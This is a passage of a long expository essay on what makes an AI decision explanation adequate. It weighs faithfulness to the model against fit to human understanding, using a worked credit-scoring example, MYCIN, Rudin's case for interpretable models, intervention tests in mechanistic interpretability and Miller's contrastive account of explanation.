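# What Counts as an Adequate Explanation of an AI Decision: Faithfulness to the Model or Fit to Human Understanding

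## What it means to explain a model's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. When a bank's software refuses a loan or a hospital's software flags a scan, an explanation can fail in two ways. It can misdescribe what the software computed, or it can describe the computation correctly in a form that the person who asked cannot use. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list the two corresponding requirements separately, as "explanation accuracy" and "meaningful". They add that the two interact, because a detailed account may be accurate but of little use to some audiences, while a short one may be easy to follow but leave out much of the system. There is disagreement about which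 requirement should take priority when they conflict.

### Models that people can and cannot read

A prediction model is a mathematical rule that turns inputs, called *features*, into an output. In lending, a feature might be an applicant's missed payments, and the output might be the probability that the applicant will default. Training sets the numbers inside the rule, called *parameters*, so that the outputs for past cases are close to what happened in those cases.

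Some of these models are small. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models by logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, and gives interpretability as a reason. Other models, according to Mittelstadt in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, contain millions of features in a web of dependent behaviours. Secrecy is often only part of the obstacle to understanding a model. Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, observes that anyone with access to a learned model can examine every bit of it and still not understand it. Technical transparency, meaning access to a system's formula, parameters, code or internal computation, therefore differs from understanding.

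Lipton's strictest test of a readable model is whether a person, given the inputs and parameters, could work through every calculation in reasonable time. A model's size matters more to this test than its type. A weighted sum with thousands of terms fails, as does a very deep decision tree, but a tiny neural network might pass.

### One refusal, three true explanations

A hypothetical bank scores applicants on three features. The score s is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment.

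s = −2.0 + 3.0 × (share of credit limit used) + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years of credit history)

The bank refuses any applicant whose score s is above 0, which is the same as a default probability above one half. One applicant uses 90% of her credit limit, has missed two payments and has three years of credit history. Her score is s = −2.0 + 2.7 + 1.6 − 0.3 = 2.0. Her default probability is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−2.0)), or about 0.88, so the bank refuses her.

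If a bank refuses an applicant and she asks why, it could give her the scoring formula. She could then recompute her own score and anyone else's. But the formula doesn't identify any one thing as the reason for her refusal, and few applicants think in log-odds.

The bank could also compare her with someone it approved, say an applicant who uses 30% of the limit, has missed no payments and has ten years of history, for a score of −2.1. The gap between the two scores is 4.1. Because the formula is a plain sum, the gap divides exactly:

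| Feature | Refused applicant | Approved reference | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit used | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 × 0.6 = 1.8 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Years of credit history | 3 | 10 | −0.1 × (−7) = 0.7 |

Numbers of this kind are *feature attributions*, each giving one feature's share in the output. The table is also a *contrastive explanation* because it explains why this outcome occurred rather than a stated alternative. The shares depend on the comparison. When she is compared with a different approved applicant, who has 20% use, one missed payment and two years of history (s = −0.8), the contributions are 2.1, 0.8 and −0.1. These numbers and those in the table are both correct, although her short credit history now counts slightly in her favour instead of against her.

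Finally, the bank could tell her what would have reversed the decision, which is a *counterfactual explanation*. Clearing both missed payments would lower s to 0.4, and she would still be refused. Cutting her credit use below about 0.23, with everything else unchanged, would reverse the decision, as would clearing both payments and cutting her use only to 0.76. Someone who had seen only the table might well have cleared the missed payments first, since their 1.6 is nearly as large as the 1.8 for credit use, and been refused again.

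Every one of these answers is true of the model, so truth alone cannot tell the bank which of them to give.

### What changes when the model is large

The exact division in the table requires each part of the input to contribute independently of the others, a property that large models lack. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this the linearity assumption. *Generalised additive models* keep this property because they sum a separate curve for each feature. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) attributes their readability to the absence of interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

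Suppose the bank adds one interaction to its formula: 1.0 × (share of limit used) × (missed payments). The refused applicant's score rises to 3.8, while the original reference applicant's stays at −2.1. To explain the gap between the scores, an analyst can start from the reference profile and change one feature at a time. If credit use changes first, it accounts for 1.8 of the gap and missed payments for 3.4. If missed payments change first, they account for 2.2 and credit use for 3.0. Nothing in the model determines which order is right, so the analyst has to adopt a convention. Shapley values, for example, average over all the orders.

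A large model has many such interactions, and all three explanations become estimates:

- In place of a readable formula, the analyst fits a *surrogate model*, a simpler model trained to imitate the large one, and reports a *fidelity score*, the rate at which the two give the same outputs. The surrogate may cover every case or only the neighbourhood of one applicant.
- Contributions now require many runs of the model on mixed profiles, part applicant and part reference. Thirty features allow more than a billion mixtures, so software usually samples them, and some of the sampled profiles resemble no real borrower.
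- A reversal has to come from a search through altered inputs. The bank can confirm any reversal that the search finds by running the model once more. It usually cannot be sure that no smaller change would have worked.

### Faithful, plausible, predictable

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does or computes. The table of contributions is faithful to the bank's original formula. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. A letter that gave the applicant's low income as the reason would convince many readers, but it would be false because income is not in the formula.

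An explanation can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users who trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights will make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to the words the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject both users' performance and users' opinions as tests of faithfulness.

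*Simulatability* is how well a person given the explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. With the bank's formula, anyone can work out that an applicant with 50% use, no missed payments and five years of history scores −1.0 and gets the loan, but someone who knows only that the first applicant should cut her use below 0.23 can't predict that result. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes this criterion as a move away from internal faithfulness and towards usefulness to whoever evaluates the model. In Lipton's older sense, simulatability is a property of the model itself and means that a person can take in the whole model at once. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses Lipton's sense and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

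An *inherently interpretable model* is one simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a short rule list. A *post-hoc explanation* is made after the fact for a model that nobody can read directly. One example is the *saliency map*, which marks the parts of an image that supposedly affect the model's output. Lipton sees an advantage in post-hoc methods because they leave an accurate model unchanged, but warns that developers who tune explanations to placate users may produce misleading ones. The label "inherently interpretable" also needs checking, since researchers had applied it to attention mechanisms, components of language models that weight the words of the input, before later tests cast doubt on whether those weights were faithful.

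### Who asks, and what they want to know

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) argue in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that people disagree about what "explainable" means because several communities use the word with different concerns. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) group people by whether they build a system, operate it, make decisions with it, are affected by those decisions, supplied its training data or examine it. Five kinds of recipient matter most in judging whether an explanation is adequate.

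The applicant wants to know whether to challenge the refusal and what to change before she applies again. A chart of how much each factor contributed answers neither question directly. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) showed participants a fictional applicant, Emily, whom an AI system had declined with a credit score of 36, next to a chart of "What affected your score". It then quizzed them about other applicants, asking whether such a chart held enough information to answer particular questions. Lenders also have a reason to withhold the most useful answer. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before. If the refused applicant owes 900 on a limit of 1,000, raising the limit to 4,000 lowers her ratio from 0.9 to 0.225, even if she repays nothing.

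Much of what a clinician wants to know when treating a patient lies outside the model. *What Clinicians Want* (2019) surveyed clinicians to turn their needs into technical requirements. *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023), on type-2 diabetes, looked for answers to clinicians' questions in authoritative medical sources that the prediction models had not used, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a risk score would not contain those answers.

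A developer uses an explanation to look for faults in the model. Lipton retells the case of a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk. A developer can catch this fault only if the explanation includes the asthma term, however odd it looks.

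An auditor asks about patterns across many decisions, such as whether a score treats one group worse than another, and can learn little about them from the explanation of a single refusal. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish safety testers, who examine possible future outputs before a system goes into use, from auditors and forensic investigators, who examine past ones.

A court has to judge one decision, so it needs reasons that the losing side can contest and some assurance that those reasons actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Explaining a decision can also be a legal duty. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of experts' views on EU data-protection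 law, cites official guidance that a lender who relies on a credit score must be able to explain it to the applicant.

### From MYCIN to the DARPA programme

The question predates machine learning's success. MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, stored medical knowledge as if-then rules supplied by human experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, reproduces part of a consultation. When MYCIN prompted the physician to say whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed its current goal (to determine the organism's category), three findings already established, and the rule that linked them to the question. Under that rule, an infection from outside the hospital would be "strongly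 suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again showed the next higher goal, which was to identify the organism. Typing HOW showed the rules or the physician's earlier answers from which a finding came.

These answers were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the program translated into English the same rules that it ran and recorded which ones had succeeded. They still disappointed some readers. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, Clancey describes an attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and his surprise at how little the explanation facility could do for a student. One rule advised against tetracycline for patients under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule but could not justify it, because the program did not contain the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones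 and blackens the permanent teeth. Other true answers reflected arbitrary choices. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because a programmer had entered one rule earlier than another.

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), who designed a prototype explanation program, required that explanations represent the program's reasoning adequately and that the system tailor them to users with different levels of expertise.

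MYCIN could explain its decisions by printing its expert-written rules, but a trained model has no such rules. In August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited proposals for a four-year research programme on the problem. The call, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), attributed the problem to AI's progress, since early systems could produce a trace of their inferences but were costly and brittle, while the learned models that replaced them were more effective but more opaque. It sought more explainable models, better interfaces for presenting explanations, and an account of the psychology of explanation. The explanations were intended for people such as intelligence analysts, and DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specified a domain expert with no expertise in machine learning. Gunning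 (2017), the programme's manager, listed the questions such a person has in a progress report, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, including "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" The call left room for both faithfulness to the model and fit to human understanding, since it invited models that a person can read as well as "story generation" to rationalise plausible explanations for models that nobody can read.

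There are four competing positions on what makes an answer to such questions adequate. The first is that an explanation must be true of the model, because people who act on a convincing but false account are worse off than people who know they have none. The second is that an explanation must fit human understanding, and so should pick out the few causes that bear on the person's question. The third is that adequacy depends on purpose, so neither standard applies everywhere, and the applicant, the developer and the court may each need a different explanation of the same refusal. The fourth is that institutions should test systems instead of explaining them, because evidence of how a system performs is a better reason to rely on it than any account of a single decision.

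## The view that an explanation must be true of the model

Supporters of faithfulness as the governing standard argue that anyone who uses an explanation to change a decision, contest it or repair the model needs it to be true, and that people usually discover it was false only after they have acted on it. Suppose the refused applicant believes a letter that falsely gives low income as the reason. She finds a better-paid job, applies again a year later and is refused again. With no explanation, she would at least have known that she still had to find out the reason.

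A convincing explanation can also hide a fault. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, retells how Zech and colleagues noticed that their neural network for detecting pneumonia was picking up the word "portable" in chest X-rays, which describes the X-ray machine and has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Radiologists would have found an explanation about cloudy lungs more convincing, and it would have given them no reason to look further. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also warns that unfaithful explanations of language models may give users unjustified confidence and obscure how a model fails. Sun treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as complementary, but the view in this section goes further and puts faithfulness first when they conflict.

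### Why readers cannot judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Comparing a model's explanations with explanations written by people has a similar flaw, since people write down what they think the model should have relied on, whereas an explanation also has to cover the model's mistakes. Some systems have a separate component that learns to write explanations from human-written examples. Its output may read well, but that training does not tie it to the model's computation. A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model itself, for example by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Researchers have several such measures, which rest on different assumptions.

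User ratings may favour the wrong explanations. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation matches the model as closely as its form allows, such as a decision tree with fewer than ten levels. A persuasive one matches the model less closely in order to suit the user's knowledge and preferences. Herman notes that people understand and trust models better when the models fit their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, then beyond some point a higher rating only means that the explanation resembles the user's mistake. A loan officer who is sure that income drives the bank's scores will prefer the letter about income to the correct table of contributions. This bias could build up across the field, because researchers imitate methods that scored well in published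 studies.

Herman's paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, but it proposes a practical remedy, which is to produce the explanation in two steps. An analyst first fits the most faithful version, say a decision tree 40 levels deep, and measures how well it matches the model. The analyst then cuts the tree to ten levels for human readers. Because the steps are separate, anyone can measure how much less accurately the smaller tree matches the model.

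Neither paper requires an explanation to be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation that approximates a model loses information, so it will differ from the model's reasoning for some inputs. Because researchers can always find such counterexamples, Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep looking for them. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for only some models, tasks or kinds of input. In lending, for example, it might describe the model well for applicants with long credit histories and badly for those with almost none. Jacovi and Goldberg left the exact measures to later work.

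### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

For decisions that deeply affect people's lives, Rudin rejects any approximation. By "explanation" she means a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour, such as the surrogates that the method LIME fits around single cases. Her argument runs as follows:

1. If the explanation matched the black box on every input, it would equal the black box. Its users could then throw the black box away and keep the explanation.
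2. An explanation that people need alongside the black box therefore differs from it somewhere. One that agrees with it on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%.
3. A person who receives an explanation cannot know whether hers is one of the wrong ones, so she cannot trust the explanation, or the model that it is meant to justify.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use inherently interpretable models, whose explanations are the computation itself.

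*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also holds that a completely faithful copy of a model would make the original interpretable, but puts more weight on having experts verify a system's outputs.

The third step is weaker than it looks, because a bank can run both the black box and the surrogate on the applicant's data and discard the explanation if the outputs differ. But matching outputs don't show that the two models reached them in the same way. Rudin makes this point separately about COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its features, and concluded that the scores depended on race even after taking account of age and criminal history. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in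 the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. The explanation that a person is "predicted to be arrested because they are black" might therefore fit the outputs and still be false of the computation. She would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

But Rudin's argument doesn't cover every post-hoc explanation. The statement that the applicant would have got the loan with credit use below about 0.23 was exactly true of the bank's original formula, and it isn't a copy of the model. Rudin objects to relying on counterfactuals because decision-makers often have to combine a score with facts outside the database. COMPAS, for instance, ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that omission themselves, but many may not know about it. They would notice it if they could see the whole model, but might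 not if they knew only what would have reversed one score.

### Three rules against more than 130 factors

Rudin's main example of an alternative is a list that a machine-learning algorithm called CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida. The first rule that fits a person decides the prediction:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
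3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, set λ to 0.005, so a further rule had to correct at least half a percent of the training cases, or about 31 people out of 6,217. The algorithm extends partial lists one rule at a time. For each it calculates the lowest total that any extension could reach, and drops the list if that is no better than the best complete list so far. When the search ends, the researchers have a proof that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data.

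Angelino and colleagues tested the method on 6,907 people, using ten splits into training and test data. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction that the person would face a new charge within two years. The CORELS lists were right in 66.5% of test cases on average (standard deviation 1.8 points), and COMPAS in 66.0% (1.9 points). Each test set had about 692 people, so the gap amounts to three or four people per set. The lists varied a little between splits, and their age bands differ slightly from those in the list that Rudin prints.

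COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin herself says its documentation indicates that it would be interpretable if published. The comparison therefore shows that courts gained no accuracy from a secret score with more than 130 inputs, but it is poor evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy. The same experiment offers better evidence, because Angelino and colleagues also ran random forests, support vector machines and other standard methods and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. But none of the methods did well. About 54% of the people in the data faced no new charge, so predicting "no" for everyone would have been right that often. Simple models may match complex ones here because the records contain little for a complex model to find.

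A short list also leaves fewer chances for data-entry errors. Rudin considers what happens if clerks enter 1% of the answers on a COMPAS form wrongly. With 130 independent answers, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. Readable rules also help in arguments about fairness, although they don't settle them. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people. Reading the rules reveals a possible reason. They use age and prior offences, and the Black people in the data were younger and had more recorded crimes on average (4.4 against 2.6).

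### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. If interpretable models were always less accurate, her proposal would mean accepting more wrong decisions in exchange for true explanations. Her theoretical argument concerns the *Rashomon set*, her term for all the models whose accuracy comes within some small margin of the best one. Because data are finite, this set can contain many quite different models, and the larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. She presents this as a conjecture, supported by how often different algorithms perform alike on the same data.

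For example, in 2018 FICO ran a credit-scoring competition whose entrants had to build a black-box model to predict default and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports that the two approaches performed equally well on FICO's data. In her own work on New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and reading the models to find and correct errors in the data brought larger gains.

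A large Rashomon set also creates a problem of choosing between models, which faithfulness can't solve. When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it found another list with accuracy comparable to that of COMPAS. This list predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three priors and for anyone under 25 with two or three. The list that Rudin prints predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will reoffend, but this one does not. Either list would give him a faithful explanation, so a court would need some other ground for choosing between them.

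Rudin wrote in 2018 that algorithms differ little on structured data, but recent benchmarks support her less than her own examples do. *TabArena* (2025) uses Elo, the chess rating system, to rank prediction methods for tabular data by how often each beats the others. The explainable boosting machine, a kind of generalised additive model, scored 1292 with tuning and several versions combined. With the same treatment, LightGBM, which adds up many decision trees, scored 1532, and the neural network RealMLP scored 1569. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 240 points means that LightGBM would do better on about four datasets in five. Even with its default settings, CatBoost, another tree-based method, scored 1432. Opaque methods have since improved further. *TabAbax* (2026) prints a later TabArena table covering 51 datasets, in which a system called Kumo-Tabular leads with 1957, while tuned and combined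 CatBoost models score 1169. The two tables rate different pools of methods, so their scores aren't comparable, but the gap between Kumo-Tabular and CatBoost in the later table is hard to reconcile with Rudin's claim as a general rule.

Some recent evidence also counts against a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be interpretable. Its developers report that it matched the tree-based method XGBoost on two datasets and fell slightly below it on a third. They also report that it beat the other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets, which suggests that choosing one of those would have meant some loss of accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites a comparison of additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off. Its own experiments compare sixteen interpretable methods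 with one another, so they don't show whether an opaque model would have been more accurate. They found that no interpretable method is consistently the best at classification, so an organisation may have to try several before it concludes that none is good enough. The "interpretability tax" that the paper reports is extra training time.

An average gap across benchmarks doesn't tell a bank or hospital whether there is a gap on its own problem, where it can matter a great deal. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, describes two hypothetical models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. An interpretable model with five variables catches 75% of cases, and an opaque one with hundreds of variables catches 85%. For every 1,000 patients about to have an arrest, the opaque model would catch 100 more. One reply in the article is that such gaps often reflect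 too little investment in interpretable alternatives. That may be true, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose between the two models now.

Rudin's policy proposals allow for such cases. One would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states a stricter version of the ban, under which the organisation must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. That would be very hard to prove, since CORELS can rule out a better list only within one class of rule lists on one set of training data, which leaves every other kind of interpretable model untested. Organisations could meet the weaker reporting requirement, and their reports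 would show where the benchmark gap matters.

### Changing the model's internal state

Nobody can write out a large language model as a short list of rules, so researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside neural networks, test claims about parts of the model. They form a hypothesis about what an internal state represents, change that state and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) calls this the intervention standard. Its advantage is that the test does not rely on the explanation being tested.

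They illustrate it with an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. The model might have first identified the state as Texas and then found its capital, or it might have gone straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced which internal features contributed to which. Here a *feature* is a pattern in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that encode its internal state, and no longer an input such as missed payments. A feature associated with Texas became active before the answer appeared, which supported the two-step account but did not confirm it. The researchers then replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered Sacramento. If the model had gone straight from Dallas to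 Austin, the swap should have made no difference.

This test is stricter than comparing outputs. A surrogate can agree with a model on every case while using features the model ignores, which is Rudin's complaint about ProPublica's analysis. An intervention can expose this error, because changing a feature the model ignores doesn't change its output. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The Dallas hypothesis was falsifiable, since a second answer of "Austin" would have counted against it.

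The experiment still depended on a *replacement model*, which the researchers had trained to imitate Claude Haiku 3.5 and built so that its components were visible. The Texas and California features they traced belong to that replacement. Researchers judge such a replacement by whether its outputs match the original's, but two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. However, the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, and predictions about interventions would tend to fail if the replacement had badly misrepresented the original. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the intervention reduces the problem without removing it. They also note that the names of features are uncertain, because a label can predict when a feature is active while describing only something correlated with what the feature does. The amount of human work is a further limit, since each traced prompt took a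 great deal of it and people use such models billions of times a day.

### Transparent models that are too large to grasp

Lipton's test of a readable model raises an objection, since a completely open model can still be too large for anyone to work through.

Rudin replies that such a model is also a black box, because her definition includes any function too complicated for a human to understand, whether or not its owner publishes it. For structured data she favours models with few terms, citing research that people can hold only about seven items in mind, and CORELS builds this preference into its search by penalising each rule. Her reply is a partial concession to the rival view, because the limits of human readers now help determine which models are acceptable. But the organisation applies the size limit when it chooses the model. After that, the explanation describes the model exactly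 and needs no further simplification.

A large model can also give short explanations of single cases. A balanced decision tree with about a thousand endpoints sends each applicant down a single path of ten conditions. *No silver bullet* warns that people who read reasons off trees and lists by hand often include conditions that don't affect the result. Suppose Rudin's list is applied to a 22-year-old woman with five prior offences. Someone reading from the top would say that she is not a male aged 18 to 20, does not have two or three priors, and has more than three. Only the last condition matters, because the list predicts arrest for everyone with more than three priors. The article proposes using software to compute reasons that are exactly true of the model and contain nothing superfluous, which can be done very efficiently for decision trees and lists.

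No such exact shortcut exists for language models. Supporters of this position can instead offer tested claims about particular computations, such as the Texas step, but each claim covers a very small part of what the model does.

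## The view that an explanation must fit human understanding

The bank in the opening example had three true explanations for one refusal, and its formula gave no basis for choosing among them. Supporters of the second position look for that basis in how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017) makes the fullest case in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that drew on more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller complains that most researchers in the field rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, although the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson. He also argues that displaying the causes of a decision doesn't explain it, because someone still has to pick out the causes that answer the question, and a lay user usually can't.

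Researchers still use this account. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), for example, adopts its idea that the listener's beliefs and expectations affect both the form of an explanation and how adequate it seems.

### Why this and not that

According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, typically something they expected. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*), he calls the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than switching on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action equally well. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, explaining why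 P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen.

Miller applies the rule to a hypothetical program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Spiders have eight legs, while beetles and flies have six. Flies have five eyes and beetles have two. If a user asks why a picture shows a spider and not a beetle, the program need only mention the legs. If the user asks why another picture shows a fly and not a beetle, it should mention the eyes, because the number of legs is the same. A full list of features would be true in both cases, but the user would have to find the relevant one. An experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon provides some support for this. They asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a category. The people describing mentioned more features overall, while the people explaining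 concentrated on those that separated the categories.

Some philosophers, including Van Bouwel and Weber, deny that every why-question has a foil. They think people who ask out of curiosity may want the whole causal chain. A more practical difficulty is that people often leave the foil unstated. The refused applicant may be asking why the bank turned her down when it approved her brother, or why it turned her down this year when it approved her last year, and these questions have different answers. Miller suggests using a normal case as the default foil. But as the opening example showed, the choice of approved applicant can decide whether her short credit history counts against her or slightly in her favour. The bank still has to choose a comparison, although it can ask her which one she has in mind.

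### Which causes people pick

A foil narrows the list of causes but often leaves too many. Kahneman and Tversky gave participants a short story in which a teenager under the influence of drugs drives a truck into Mr Jones's car and kills him. Hilton, a psychologist, later counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in it. Participants completed a sentence beginning "if only". Those who read that Mr Jones took an unusual route home were more likely to change the route, and those who read that he left work early were more likely to change the time. People tend to select what was abnormal, which is why faulty seals seem a better explanation of the 1986 Challenger shuttle explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. Their selection also depends on whose point of view they take. When other participants imagined themselves as the teenager's relatives, they more often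 changed what the teenager did.

Miller himself describes this selection as biased. In one experiment he reports, two people each took a pen, leaving none. Participants rated the person who lacked permission as more than three times as strong a cause of the shortage as the person who had it. A bank that selected causes as people do might therefore name the applicant's missed payments, which sound blameworthy, ahead of her credit use, which contributed more to the score.

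A longer explanation can be more informative than a short one. Kulesza and colleagues varied the accuracy and completeness of a song recommender's explanations. Participants understood the recommender best when its explanations were both accurate and complete, although these took more effort to read. Accurate but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. This is a difficulty for a view that favours a few selected causes, unless the selection happens to match what each user wants to know.

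People also find causes more satisfying than statistics. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most students got about 50%. Likewise, telling the refused applicant that 88% of people with her profile default doesn't explain why they do. "Because you missed two payments" sounds better, but it states a cause of her score, and she may hear it as a claim about what makes people default, which the model doesn't establish.

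### One cause or three

Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who was gaining weight, tired and nauseous. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant, which accounts for all three symptoms, to the explanation that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had caught a stomach virus. This fits the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory that people favour explanations that cite fewer causes, account for more observations and cohere with what they already believe.

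In Cheryl's case the preference is probably sound, since three unrelated causes seldom coincide. But it misleads people when the single cause is rare enough. Suppose a disease that causes all three symptoms affects 1 person in 10,000, while three other complaints each affect 1 person in 10 and cause a different one of the symptoms. If the complaints are independent, 1 person in 1,000 has all three, so that combination is ten times as likely as the disease. When the psychologist Tania Lombrozo tested this kind of case, participants still leaned towards the single disease after she told them how common each condition was, and chose the combination only when it was much more likely. The bias weakened when she gave them the probability of the combination directly.

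Simplicity is an even worse guide to a trained model. A doctor guessing at hidden causes has some reason to expect one illness instead of three, but there is no reason to expect a model with millions of parameters to base a score on one feature. Preferring explanations that fit existing beliefs can also mislead, because it favours explanations that leave out oddities such as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model.

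### Explanation as conversation

Hilton distinguishes finding out why an event happened from conveying it to someone. He treats the second task as a conversation, subject to the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative talk, which require speakers to say what they believe, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. Slugoski and colleagues found that people do adapt their explanations to what they think the listener knows. Their participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. They talked about the circumstances of the fight if they believed the listener already knew about George's character, and about his character if they believed the listener already knew the circumstances.

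Too much detail can make an explanation worse, even when all of it is true. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made both groups' predictions less extreme. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when participants were told that the facts had been picked at random. Participants in the first experiment had apparently assumed that the facts were mentioned because they mattered. By the same reasoning, a bank that lists thirty factors, most with tiny contributions, could weaken an applicant's understanding of the two that decided her case. The experiments did not involve AI systems, so applying them to AI explanations is an inference, but it supports the view without assuming that readers are lazy.

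A conversation also lets the listener say what is still missing. Miller imagines a user who asks the arthropod program why it labelled a picture a spider, then how it found eight legs, then how it knows that spiders have eight, and finally why it did not consider an octopus. The answers refer to the picture, the leg count, the training data and the purpose of the program, which sorts only arthropods. No single chart would have covered all four. Miller also cites the philosopher Douglas Walton, who proposes checking whether an explanation has succeeded by asking the listener new questions, because people can believe they understand when they do not. This test is close to simulatability, and it answers the objection that the view only measures whether people are pleased.

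### Searching for the nearest different outcome

An applicant who asks what she should have done differently is asking a contrastive question, namely why she was refused rather than approved. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a general method for answering such questions. In their example, a bank tells a person that it denied him a loan because his income was £30,000 and would have offered one if his income had been £45,000. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or change the next one, and argue that none of these aims requires describing the model's internal logic.

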